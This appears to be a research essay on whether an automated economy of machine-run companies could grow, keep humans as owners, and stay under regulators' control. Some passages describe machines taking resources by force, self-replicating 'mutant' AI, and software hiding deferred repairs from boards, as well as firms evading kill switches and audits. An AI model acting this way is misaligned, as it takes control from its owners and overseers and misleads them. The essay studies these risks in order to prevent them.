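$$\rho A x = x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}(A)}$$

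where the bottom of the fraction is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Roughly, this number is the fraction of its output that the economy must put back in order to stay the same size.

Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots can serve as an example, although he gave no quantities for it. Suppose that it takes 2 tonnes of steel and 0.1 robots to make a robot, because the robots on the assembly line wear out, and that producing a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 robots. The matrix is

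$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with steel in the first row and column. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.684, so the growth factor is 1.46. A loop that starts with 292 tonnes of steel and 100 robots can use all the steel to make 146 robots. Building them wears out about 15 of the old robots, and the other 85 produce 427 tonnes of steel. Both goods have grown by 46%, and the companies can repeat the process.

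If a tonne of steel uses up 0.5 robots instead of 0.2, the eigenvalue rises to 1.05 and the growth factor falls to 0.95, so the loop wears out its robots faster than it can replace them. At 0.2 robots per tonne, the loop still grows by a factor of 1.17 after people take a fifth of its output.

| Robots used up per tonne of steel | Share of output that people take | Growth factor | Output after ten periods, starting from 100 |
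|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 1.46 | About 4,400 |
| 0.2 | One-fifth | 1.17 | About 480 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.95 | About 61 |

People could take up to about 32% of the first loop's output without making it shrink, but taking anything from the inefficient loop would make it fail sooner.

The companies can also make a profit. Suppose a robot sells for 3.42 tonnes of steel. The steel company uses up 0.2 robots, worth 0.68 tonnes, to produce a tonne of steel. The robot company uses up 2 tonnes of steel and a tenth of a robot, together worth 2.34 tonnes, to produce a robot worth 3.42 tonnes. Each company earns a 46% profit on its inputs every period. They could keep their accounts in dollars or in tonnes, and neither would need to sell anything to a person.

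The objection that a web would have no customers fails in principle, because companies can be each other's customers. A loop still fails when production is too wasteful. In the inefficient version, both companies lose about 5% in each period at any price that treats them equally, and finding more buyers within the loop wouldn't help. The two-good example also assumes a supply of ore, land and energy, which a real loop would have to find or make.

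### Expansion or consumption

Von Neumann's model describes an economy that reinvests everything in growth. McAllester describes the opposite, an automated economy that exists to provide what people buy. Both economies could consist of profit-seeking companies, but they differ in where prices come from.

People never buy engines or blast furnaces directly, so these goods have no retail price. McAllester uses a result from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to assign each a "shadow price", roughly the value that one more unit would add to what people eventually consume. Kantorovich showed that no small change in production can improve matters if and only if, at these prices, every process in use breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. A central planner trying to serve consumers could therefore settle on the same plan as a crowd of profit-seeking companies.

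Under this arrangement, the steel and robot loop's products would have a shadow price of zero if nothing it made ever led to something a person bought. Any land it occupied would still be valuable because people could use it for something else, so the loop would run at a loss and the companies would have to close. In von Neumann's version, the same companies earn 46% in each period because steel is valuable for making robots and robots are valuable for making steel. Profit therefore keeps companies working for people only if prices depend on what people buy.

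McAllester suggests that purchases would reflect what people value more accurately if everyone had the same basic income. People with no income couldn't influence prices, however badly they needed food. He also worries that a system pursuing his goal automatically might go wrong as the economy changed. Prices shift as production does, so somebody would have to keep measuring them, and the model doesn't guarantee that anybody would. The model also leaves out growth, so it can't determine how much an economy should reinvest and how much people should consume now.

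When economists add growth, the two kinds of economy become hard to tell apart. Modern growth theories, unlike von Neumann's, assign value to consumption. Yet *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* notes that, under fairly general conditions, the best long-run path is the same as the path of fastest expansion, apart from an initial stretch. Economists call such results turnpike theorems because a driver on a long journey does best to get on the motorway early, even if it doesn't pass the destination.

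In the steel and robot example, people who take a fifth of the output every period receive about 95 units in the tenth period. If they take nothing until then, a fifth of the output is about 890 units. A patient population might therefore choose to live modestly for years while its companies built little except machines. An outsider who saw steel going into robots and robots going into steelworks couldn't tell whether the companies were saving on people's behalf or had stopped serving them. The outsider would learn more by checking whether people could draw on the savings when they asked.

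### People and machines as users of the same resources

The demand objection seems natural partly because economists usually treat people as the ones who consume and machines as things that help them produce. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, removes the distinction. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, treats people and machines as two types of entity. Each type absorbs part of what the economy produces in order to maintain itself and multiply, and each supplies labour in return. A person absorbs food and housing, for example, and a machine absorbs electricity and spare parts. The accounts balance when

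$$X^h + X^m = F(A^h L^h,\; A^m L^m,\; T)$$

The left side is everything that people (*h*) and machines (*m*) absorb. The right side is what the economy produces from their labour, *L*, at their levels of productivity, *A*, and from a resource in fixed supply, *T*, such as land or energy. The equation still holds if people absorb nothing. Spending on a machine's electricity counts even if the machine isn't conscious and doesn't enjoy it.

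Korinek then asks what combinations of people and machines an economy could support. Machines that are not very productive compete with people, so more machines mean fewer people, but more productive machines can support a larger human population. Suppose that a machine uses 5 units of output a year. If it adds only 4, there is 1 unit less for everyone else, whereas if it adds 8, there are 3 more for people. But because land is fixed, each new machine will probably add less than the one before it. An economy run for people would stop building when the next machine added only 5, since any more would reduce what was left for them. An economy in which machines kept what they produced might keep building.

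Who controls the resources determines which combination comes about. Machines could gain resources through the market if they started with some wealth, or if they accumulated wealth faster than people by being more productive or more patient. They could also gain resources outside the market, through superior intelligence or force. Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". He thinks the danger lies in the scarcity of things that nobody can make more of, which matches the endings of Critch's stories. He suggests policies such as a guaranteed subsistence income and property rights that only people could hold.

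The framework shows that an economy without people is logically consistent, but its equations also fit an economy in which people consume nearly everything it produces. It gives no figures for how productive machines would have to be.

### How fast machines could build machines

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the economic models that try to fill this gap. In the simplest ones, the important quantity is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If that number is *A*, the economy puts a share *s* of its output into new machines, and a fraction *d* of the old ones wears out each year, the stock of machines *K* changes at the rate

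$$\dot{K} = sAK - dK$$

If *A* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, reinvesting everything makes the stock grow by 40% a year, while reinvesting a fifth only replaces what wears out. Today's economy can't grow this way for long, because extra machines are of little use without extra people to run them. Growth would speed up greatly once machines could do that work too.

Trammell and Korinek point out that machines could drive rapid growth even if people still had to help produce consumer goods. Only the production of machines has to run without people. A web would therefore not have to automate childcare, religious services or professional sport, which people may prefer other people to provide. Jobs that will always need a human offer no protection if they are outside the loop.

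Trammell and Korinek also examine the objection that natural resources would soon run out. Owners of natural resources currently receive less than 5% of income, and sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. In one of their models, land receives a fixed 5% of income, and automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. If technology improves by 1% a year, long-run growth then rises from about 1.5% to 20% a year, so resources slow growth in this model but don't prevent it. They accept that growth couldn't continue forever on a fixed supply of resources, and they expect land and energy to become more important as the economy grows.

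The most detailed estimate, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), applies von Neumann's method to the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumed that AI and robots could replace all human labour but that nothing else about production changed. He found that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, a growth factor of roughly 2. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories, it would still double in well under two years. The steel and robot example is the same calculation with only two industries.

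The estimate is so high because automated economies can reinvest much more. People currently consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder calculates that if an automated economy reinvested half of its output, it would double every 20 months, and so would the amount people received. An economy could therefore grow quickly while still serving people, although Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with each other.

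Robots are a minor expense. A robot that cost $30,000 and did the work of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running day and night. Binder found that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not greatly change the growth rate. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could also become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

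These figures describe an economy that already has the right equipment. Binder also modelled the transition to such an economy, using a simplified set of 71 sectors. In that model, overall output takes several years to double because the economy starts with few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

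The estimate is cautious in using 2017 methods, because companies designed them around human workers and could find better ones for robots. But it makes the generous assumptions that AI could do all the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, and that robots could do the physical work at every mine and building site. The growth rate is also calculated from average purchases, so it doesn't prove that an automated economy could make every item it needed.

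### The parts that are hardest to make

In 1980, participants in a NASA summer study designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. They expected it to produce most of its parts by weight, but some of the hardest to make, such as electronics, might still have to come from Earth. A production web would face the same difficulty in making everything it needs.

Suppose that every mining robot needs one processor from outside the loop, and that the outside supplier makes 50,000 a year. The loop can then build no more than 50,000 robots a year, however much steel it has. Its output could double quickly at first, but its stock of robots would level off once it reached that limit. In von Neumann's method, likewise, the slowest-growing essential good limits the growth of all the others. Binder's finding about the cost of chips doesn't remove the problem, because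 a tenfold rise in chip prices would be only a nuisance, but production can stop if nobody will sell the loop a chip it needs.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a self-sustaining industrial base would have to extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, build new factories and power plants, and produce the chips for the AI that controls the robots. Advanced chips are probably the hardest of these to produce within the closed loop. The machines that print their finest patterns come almost entirely from one Dutch company, ASML, which relies on highly specialised suppliers of mirrors and lasers.

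A production web might not need the best chips. Older designs are easier to manufacture, though they need more silicon and electricity to do the same work. Binder's result suggests the economy would still grow almost as fast if that made computing ten times as expensive. His estimate doesn't cover a web that could make only very primitive chips, which might make the AI running the factories too slow or too expensive to be useful.

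Robots also still lack skilled hands. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of "an extremely drunk person", while noting that they were improving rapidly. Binder argues that control has held robots back more than hardware has. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through them, so a machine can do delicate work if something competent directs it. By August 2026, AI-controlled robots with cameras and simple grippers could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but maintaining a chip factory is much harder.

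For a while, people could also do the tasks that machines can't. Binder considers an economy in which machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks. Because the workers freed from those tasks could move to the remaining one, production could grow about twentyfold before it ran short of people. He expects engineers to automate the last tasks by then. The calculation assumes that the displaced workers could learn the missing task, which seems reasonable for sorting parts but less so for repairing a lithography machine. Until the last tasks were automated, the web wouldn't be closed, and those workers could still stop production by going on strike.

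### Why a loop that could run might not form

Even if a loop could make everything it needed and had a growth factor well above 1, companies would still have to choose to put their output into it. Alexander argues that nobody would do so on purpose, so a loop that is possible might not form.

Competition gives a company no reason to turn away human customers. If a person pays the market price for a tonne of steel, the steel company can use the money to buy robots, just as if another company had paid. A company grows more slowly when it gives people money without getting back anything that helps it expand, as it does with dividends and many taxes. In the steel and robot example, companies that reinvest everything grow by a factor of 1.46 each period, while those that give people a fifth of their output grow by 1.17. If the two groups start equal, the first produces about nine times as much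 as the second after ten periods.

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* makes a similar argument about real firms. Those that paid profits to households would probably lose out to firms that had no effective owners or belonged to other firms. Households would then have less to spend each year. People would stop being customers because they had no money, without any company refusing to serve them. This mechanism is missing from Critch and Russell's analysis.

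Human owners are at less of a disadvantage than this comparison suggests, because they can also tell their companies to reinvest everything, and many owners of fast-growing companies already go years without a dividend. Competition therefore favours low payments to people, at least for a time, but doesn't by itself favour companies without human owners. The danger is greater if the competition never ends, because owners who took money out would always fall behind those who didn't. The 2019 paper also gives a reason to doubt that companies each trying to grow as fast as possible would produce the fastest growth overall, which is that each company affects demand for the others' products.

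A loop might also form because buyers can't tell good machines from bad ones. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines use resources to multiply, and tend to produce more than one copy each. If nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly, prices no longer direct resources to where they are most useful. In this model, a loop can form without anyone wanting it or any company competing ruthlessly. The remedy would be better inspection, which might be practical for robots in a factory but harder for software that can copy itself in seconds.

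The shift from human to machine customers could also hurt companies. Suppose people buy 80 of the 100 units an economy produces and companies buy the other 20 as investment. Layoffs then reduce people's purchases to 60. If companies raise investment to 40, total sales stay at 100, although sofa makers shrink and makers of robot arms grow. If investment stays at 20, total sales fall to 80, and many firms will see no reason to build new factories. The kind of slump that worries Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas could therefore arrive before the machine economy is large enough to replace the lost customers.

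Binder expects the opposite problem. Once AI could run robots well, investors would compete so hard for machinery and construction workers that the prices of physical goods would rise. Idle factories would reopen, and factory employment might rise while the boom lasted. The two predictions differ mainly because Binder's companies expect large profits from building machines, whereas the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* can invest only in replacing their own staff. If office jobs disappeared several years before robots became useful, the slump would be more likely to come first. The slump would probably delay a production web rather than prevent one, because the profits from machines that build machines don't depend on people's spending.

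As of the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek had found little sign that machines making machines were driving growth in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, where such a boom ought to appear. They caution that some theories predict a sudden change with very little warning in the economic statistics.

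## Whether human owners would keep their share and their control

Companies that earn their revenue by selling to each other could still make people rich, as long as people owned them. The steel and robot companies in the earlier example earn 46% on their inputs each period without selling anything to a person, and the profit belongs to the shareholders. People would lose that benefit if the human ownership share, the fraction of the automated economy's wealth that people own, shrank to almost nothing. They could also keep their shares but lose any practical way to control the companies.

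### The price of saving less

Critch feared that companies aiming only to acquire more resources would outgrow owners who spent money on human ends. Christiano replied in the comments on the 2021 essay that this would happen very slowly. He estimated that a group saving 95% of its income, when the average was 99%, would lose about half of its share by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is smaller than he thought. The group's wealth grows 95/99 as fast as everyone else's, so it multiplies by

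$$10{,}000^{95/99} \approx 6{,}900$$

and the group keeps 69% of its original share. Christiano's figure would be right if the group kept 95% of everything it had each year, capital included, while the others kept 99% and the economy grew by 73% a year. Growing 10,000-fold would then take about 17 years, and the group would fall about 4% further behind in each of them.

Either way, the loss is modest for so much growth, but only because the saving rates differ by just four percentage points. Christiano himself mentioned that power-seeking companies might benefit from a much larger gap, since the world currently saves about 25% of its income and such companies might save nearly all of theirs.

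| Others save | People save | People's wealth multiplies by | Fraction of their original share that people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 6,900 | 69% |
| 100% | 75% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 100 | 1% |
| 100% | 25% | 10 | 0.1% |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for people who start with some capital. A household that earns $200,000 and spends $150,000 saves 25%. If its investment income later reaches $15 million and it still spends $150,000, it saves 99%. People would keep saving only a quarter of their income if their spending rose as fast as their wealth. That could happen, but competition doesn't force it. The row is much more accurate for people with little capital, because they have to spend most of what they receive.

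### Spending a fixed part of one's wealth

Some owners, such as university endowments, aim to spend a steady fraction of what they own. In an economy growing at its maximum rate, as in von Neumann's model, all output goes back into production, so the rate of return equals the growth rate. Call this rate *r*. If people spend a fraction *c* of their wealth *W* each year, and their spending is too small to slow the whole economy *K*, then

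$$\dot{W} = (r-c)W, \qquad \dot{K} = rK, \qquad \frac{W(t)}{K(t)} = \frac{W(0)}{K(0)}\,e^{-ct}$$

If people spend a fraction *c* of their wealth each year, their share of the economy shrinks at the rate *c*, however fast the economy grows. At 4% a year, their share halves in about 17 years. If the economy grows continuously at 30% a year, it becomes about 180 times as large in that time, so people's wealth still grows about 90-fold. Someone who started with $100,000 and spent $4,000 in the first year would then have about $9 million and spend about $360,000 a year.

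This result requires an owner who isn't human and spends nothing. When people hold a large share *h* of the economy, their own spending slows its growth, and their share falls only at the rate *c*(1 − *h*). If they own everything, their share doesn't fall at all, although thrifty people still gain share from the others. If they start with 99% and spend 4% of their wealth a year, their share takes about 115 years to fall to 50%. Non-human owners would therefore matter far less when they first appeared than once they held a large part of the economy.

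Those owners could be robots or charitable foundations. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Only a tiny fraction of people stay economically relevant, as owners of robots in places that still allow it, and stock indices become increasingly disconnected from human prosperity. A less exotic possibility is a charitable foundation that commits itself to spending slowly. No person would own it, though it might still serve people. Trammell, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expects such foundations to receive a growing share of income. American law generally makes foundations spend at least 5% of their assets a year, which would barely slow the growth of one that earned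 30%.

The human share would also shrink if people earned lower returns than machines. The reason they would, as a reader of Trammell and Patel's essay summarised it, is that rapid change creates new forms of capital, and AI systems will know which of them are valuable before human investors do. If machines earned 30% a year and people earned 25% and spent 4% of their capital, the human share would fall at 9% a year and halve in under eight years. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes a hopeful possibility in which people become a class of rentiers, contributing little and living well on what they own, but it doesn't expect ownership to keep them in charge.

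Small savers already face an early form of this problem. They can't easily invest in private firms, which held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. But an information gap alone isn't enough to support the reader's conclusion that the human share would go to roughly zero. People could hire AI advisers too, so the systems that invest for themselves would have to stay better informed than those advisers.

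### What a smaller share would buy

A person whose wealth has multiplied 90-fold can buy far more of anything factories can make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that in an astronomically large economy even a tiny fraction of income would be a fortune. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* objects that the fraction would buy little if growth was mostly in things like computing while food stayed scarce and other uses competed for it. It cites the role of biofuels in recent famines, when fuel producers competed with people for crops.

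If the price of land rises in line with the whole economy, land becomes 180 times as expensive while the saver's wealth grows 90-fold, so she can afford half as much land as before. How much she can buy of anything in fixed supply depends on her share of total wealth, while for everything else it depends on her absolute wealth.

For now the second claim matters more, because natural resources receive less than 5% of income. But Trammell and Korinek explain that if production depends on a fixed resource that machines can't replace, the resource eventually limits growth and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%. People who had sold their land to buy shares in robot makers would then have made a bad trade. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a model of scarcity rents, the income that goes to owners of things nobody can produce more of. In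 that model, who benefits from automation depends on how income and scarce assets are distributed, and on whether the same people hold both. A family could live through a steep fall in its share of the economy if it owned its farm and water supply, but might not if it rented.

Most homeowners are in a weaker position than they might think, because little of a typical house's value lies in the land. Trammell and Patel note that the median American house price, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

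Political influence also depends partly on relative wealth. If people and machine-run companies both pay for lobbying, a 90-fold increase in people's budget doesn't help them when the companies' budget has grown 180-fold. Votes, however, don't lose weight when the voter's share of wealth shrinks. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that people could vote to keep AI out of critical sectors, or to let AI-run corporations grow only if they had earned trust. This helps as long as the state obeys its voters, which Kulveit doubts.

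Trammell and Patel answer that doubt by arguing that people can have real power by being necessary for production or by being able to destroy it, and that the ability to destroy may stay widespread after labour is no longer needed. They mention engineered viruses as an example of what disgruntled people might threaten, though they hope for something milder. The reader who doubted that people would keep their capital objected that biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. The state would also have a reason to keep a population that could make such threats small and closely watched. The objection seems right about viruses, but it has less force against ways of stopping machines.

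### People who start with nothing

An average share hides a great deal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 90 times nothing is nothing. Trammell and Patel report how American households' holdings of public shares were divided in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Portion of publicly traded shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
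| Poorest half | 1% |

If capital received all income, most people would depend on the small portions at the bottom of the table. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich went on saving at higher rates and earning higher returns, inequality would keep rising, and a family that spent its fortune could almost never rebuild it. Poor countries would also struggle to catch up with rich ones, because they have done so mainly by putting cheap labour to better use.

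Wages might rescue some people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes buyers who enjoy machine-made goods, *K*, and human services, *L*, according to

$$u(K,L) = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Consumers at first like machine-made goods much more than human services, but tire of those goods as they get more of them. If the supply of human services stays at 1, workers receive about 9% of spending when *K* is 1, and 99% when *K* is 10. People with no capital could then earn most of the income, because their services would be the only thing still scarce.

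The example works because its buyers already have all the machine-made goods they want, whereas a robot company that buys steel to build more robots can always use more. If such companies did most of the spending, workers could hope to receive a large part of only the human owners' spending, and those owners' share of the economy might be falling.

### Taxes and public funds

Christiano thought the savings arithmetic left out something larger than itself, since taxes typically move far more from high savers to low savers than the differences he had calculated. Adding a tax to the earlier equations supports him. Suppose the government takes a fraction *t* of all non-human wealth each year and gives it to people, who add it to their savings and still spend a fraction *c* of what they own. The human share *h* then changes at the rate

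$$\dot{h} = (1-h)(t - ch)$$

and settles at *t*/*c* if the tax is lower than the rate of spending. With people spending 4% a year, a tax of only 1% would stop the decline at 25%, and a tax of 4% would eventually return the whole economy to human hands. If people spent the payments as they arrived, a 1% tax would only slow the decline. Once their share was small, it would shrink by 3% a year instead of 4%.

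How people use the revenue therefore matters as much as the rate. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds something similar for a country whose automated firms increasingly belong to foreigners. Putting the revenue into a public fund that buys shares raises national saving and brings ownership back into the country, whereas paying it out to the public doesn't do both. When the excess profits from automation approach half of output, the simulated country goes bankrupt if it leaves them untaxed. With every recommended policy in place, it stays solvent, but the policies can do no more than keep foreign ownership below 60%.

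Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider an even more extreme case, in which an AI system owns all the capital and people live entirely on taxes. They compare the government to someone harvesting a growing tree. If it takes a fraction *τ* each year of what remains after the AI has spent money on its own goals, people have more to consume now, but the tree grows more slowly. With a standard assumption about how people value consumption, and a discount factor *β* that measures their patience, the best rate maximises

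$$\ln \tau + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\ln(1-\tau), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \tau = 1-\beta$$

If people discount the future by 4% a year, the rate is also 4%. It applies to the capital as well as the year's output, so it resembles a wealth tax more than a tax on profits. The rate doesn't depend on the AI's goals. If people care more about steady consumption and capital grows by 20% a year, the rate rises to about 11%.

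In this model, people own nothing and still get richer every year for as long as the capital grows. This is strong evidence that the ownership share isn't the only thing that matters. But the AI in the model pays its taxes without hiding its capital, moving it abroad or pressuring the government, so the model gives the best tax rate for a state that can still collect taxes.

Moving capital would be easier in a fast-growing economy. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If all the investor's new investment goes to the other country, capital there doubles in about a decade at 5% returns, but within a year at 100% returns. They want countries to agree on a progressive capital tax, but admit that agreement will probably become harder to reach. Taxing land would avoid the problem, since nobody can move it, but a land tax can't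 raise more than the land earns. Trammell and Patel also suggest making the richest savers spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. If the rule also covered foundations and companies, it would act directly on the gap in spending that makes the human share fall.

Governments could prepare before the new wealth appears. Korinek and Lockwood discuss three ways to do so:

- a sovereign wealth fund, through which the state owns shares on the public's behalf;
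- universal basic capital, which gives each person shares of their own;
- windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits.

They compare owning shares early to insurance, because the shares pay a lot only if AI transforms the economy, which is when wage taxes would fail. Imas notes that Alaska and the United Arab Emirates already have large public funds. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes "social automation funds" for a similar reason. It argues that ordinary corporate taxes leave ownership as concentrated as before, and that a flat tax on each robot does not distinguish between robots that replace workers and robots that help them. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policy proposals that include public wealth funds.

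### Owning a company without directing it

Shares give people a claim on profits but don't guarantee influence over the company. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that as big American companies came to have thousands of small shareholders, control passed to managers who owned very little of the business.

Behar (2026), in *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism*, lists shareholders' rights to elect directors, request information and raise concerns with management, and argues that the US government is weakening them. Automation could make these rights useless even if the law stayed the same. A saver whose pension fund holds shares in 3,000 companies, with ten votes a year at each, has an interest in 30,000 votes a year. Studying each for an hour would take her 15 years of full-time work, so she leaves the voting to the fund,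 which may leave it to software.

If software votes an investor's shares as she would after careful thought, she has more influence than she ever had through a busy fund manager. This applies Christiano's argument about aligned companies to investors. She loses control when she can neither check how the software votes nor replace it with something better.

Directors would face the same difficulty inside the company. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns about unverified shortcuts, and these could look like good management. If a mill's software postponed furnace repairs that no report covers, profits and the share price would rise, and the board would have good reason to be pleased until the furnace cracked. The board could still dismiss the chief executive, but that would help only if the replacement weren't another copy of the same system.

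Companies can also deliberately separate voting power from financial ownership. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes while owning less than 15% of the shares. Anthropic made similar plans for its stock market listing. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes special shares that would give the seven co-founders extra votes, and a trust above them that controls who sits on the board. Such shares are common in technology companies, where they protect founders from pressure by other shareholders.

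Without the extra votes, Anthropic's founders would have limited voting power. According to Thairath Online, a Thai news site, each holds at least 1.6% of the equity, or at least about 11% together. BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* reports that Google owns about 14% but has no vote.

People hold all the power in this structure, so it isn't an example of machines escaping their owners. But it weakens the hope that public funds would give the public a say, because a government that bought shares on Google's terms would receive only money. The trust may offer another way to keep companies in human hands, since it gives control to people whose job is to protect a mission rather than an investment, but it would work only as long as the trustees understood what the company was doing.

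### Companies that own each other

Funds and companies that buy each other's shares could push human owners out of control without taking any of their wealth. Suppose four automated companies each own 20% of each of the other three. Between them they hold 60% of the votes at every company, and people hold the remaining 40%. Each company earns 100 from its business and pays out everything it receives. Since a company also collects dividends from the other three, its total payout *D* is

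$$D = 100 + 0.6D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = 250$$

People receive 40% of that from each company, or 100, for a total of 400 from all four, which is the group's entire profit. Alexander was right that people are the ultimate owners, but in this case they don't ultimately control the votes. If the four companies' software always supports the existing management, human shareholders may never win a vote even though they ultimately own all four companies.

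Human owners could also stop receiving the profits. If the companies voted to reinvest everything they earned, people's shares would become more valuable on paper, but nobody could make the companies pay a dividend. An individual could still sell her shares and spend the proceeds, but people as a whole could do so only if they found outside buyers. If those buyers were automated companies, each sale would reduce the human share.

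In many countries, company law stops a subsidiary from voting the shares it holds in its parent. That rule wouldn't apply to the four companies, because none of them alone controls another. Japanese companies held large blocks of each other's shares for decades, partly to keep out unwanted buyers, so the arrangement doesn't need advanced technology. But human managers ran those companies, and governments and investors eventually pressed them into selling many of the holdings.

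### Buying back some control

If ownership can weaken like this, plans to share out the wealth should also differ in how much power they give people. Trammell and Ho (2026) rank them by that power in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. A basic income gives people money, but they have only indirect control, through voting for a government. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state votes as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares and votes directly to citizens. The ranking isn't strict, because a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might achieve more than millions of small shareholders who never agreed.

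Trammell and Ho don't think a basic income would necessarily collapse once people's labour was worthless. Developed countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose work isn't considered valuable, and such support could continue. This precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because retired people vote in large numbers, have children who still work, and live in states that other people run. Their pensions therefore don't depend on goodwill in an economy where no human labour is needed.

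The strongest option on Trammell and Ho's list is a kill switch. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and a device that could direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Owners could then withhold machines as workers now withhold labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly to illustrate the principle, and warn that it would be very dangerous if done badly. It would still work under the four-company arrangement, because owners could shut down their furnaces however anybody voted. But the companies would have a strong incentive to build new furnaces without switches, so citizens would need a government that could inspect them.

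## Whether regulators could follow, steer or stop the web

Even if citizens could switch off their own machines, inspectors would still have to find the furnaces that companies had built without switches. Most other plans for keeping the web under human control also depend on a public authority that can see what the companies are doing and make them change. In Critch's stories, the authorities fail because their audits find nothing useful, countries compete to host the companies, and people become too dependent on the products to risk a shutdown. Real regulators have faced milder versions of these problems, with mixed results.

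### Speed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when an investment firm set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' algorithms bought the contracts and traded them rapidly with one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The fall spread to individual shares, and some sold for a cent.

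An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall in this "flash crash" by pausing trading in the futures for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. Buyers came back, and by about 3 p.m. most shares had recovered. Critch and Russell credit people with reversing the damage, which is partly right, because exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and American prosecutors took five years to charge a London trader whose fake orders they believed had contributed.

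The rules that followed mostly work at machine speed. Exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes, and later replaced these pauses with price bands that block trades outside a set range. Brokers must now run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. If the main index falls 7% in a day, all trading normally stops for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. Regulators also required a single record of every order in the market, which took more than a decade to build. The new safeguards have also caused problems. On one morning in August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than a thousand times, which made it harder to work out what the funds were worth.

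The crash shows that people can restrain systems much faster than themselves if they set the limits in advance. But it was an unusually easy case, because the harm showed up in a single number, nearly everyone agreed that it was harm, and a short pause did little damage. A production web that took 1% more of a region's water each year would never trigger a limit designed for sudden changes. Regulators would also need limits on totals that grow slowly, and would have to set them before water ran short.

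*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes three layers of supervision for markets in which AI agents trade. Automated overseers would watch every transaction. A second set of systems would examine whatever the overseers flagged and could temporarily freeze accounts. Human experts would decide only the hardest cases. If a web made 10 million deals a day, the overseers flagged one in a thousand and the second layer settled 99% of those, 100 cases a day would be left for the experts. They could manage that number, but a kind of harm that the overseers didn't detect would never reach them.

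### The cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* explains why companies might not want closer scrutiny. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, but the cost of checking the results depends on human time. The paper therefore treats people's capacity to check as the scarce resource in an automated economy.

For example, a safety plan for a furnace might cost 100 to write and 20 to check. Once software can write the plan for 1, checking makes up nearly all of the cost. If an unchecked plan causes 40 of damage on average, mostly to the neighbours, the check is worth making. But a company that would have to pay for only 5 of the damage can skip the check and spend 6 in total, while a careful competitor spends 21. If companies were liable for all the damage, skipping the check would bring the total to 41, so checking would be cheaper.

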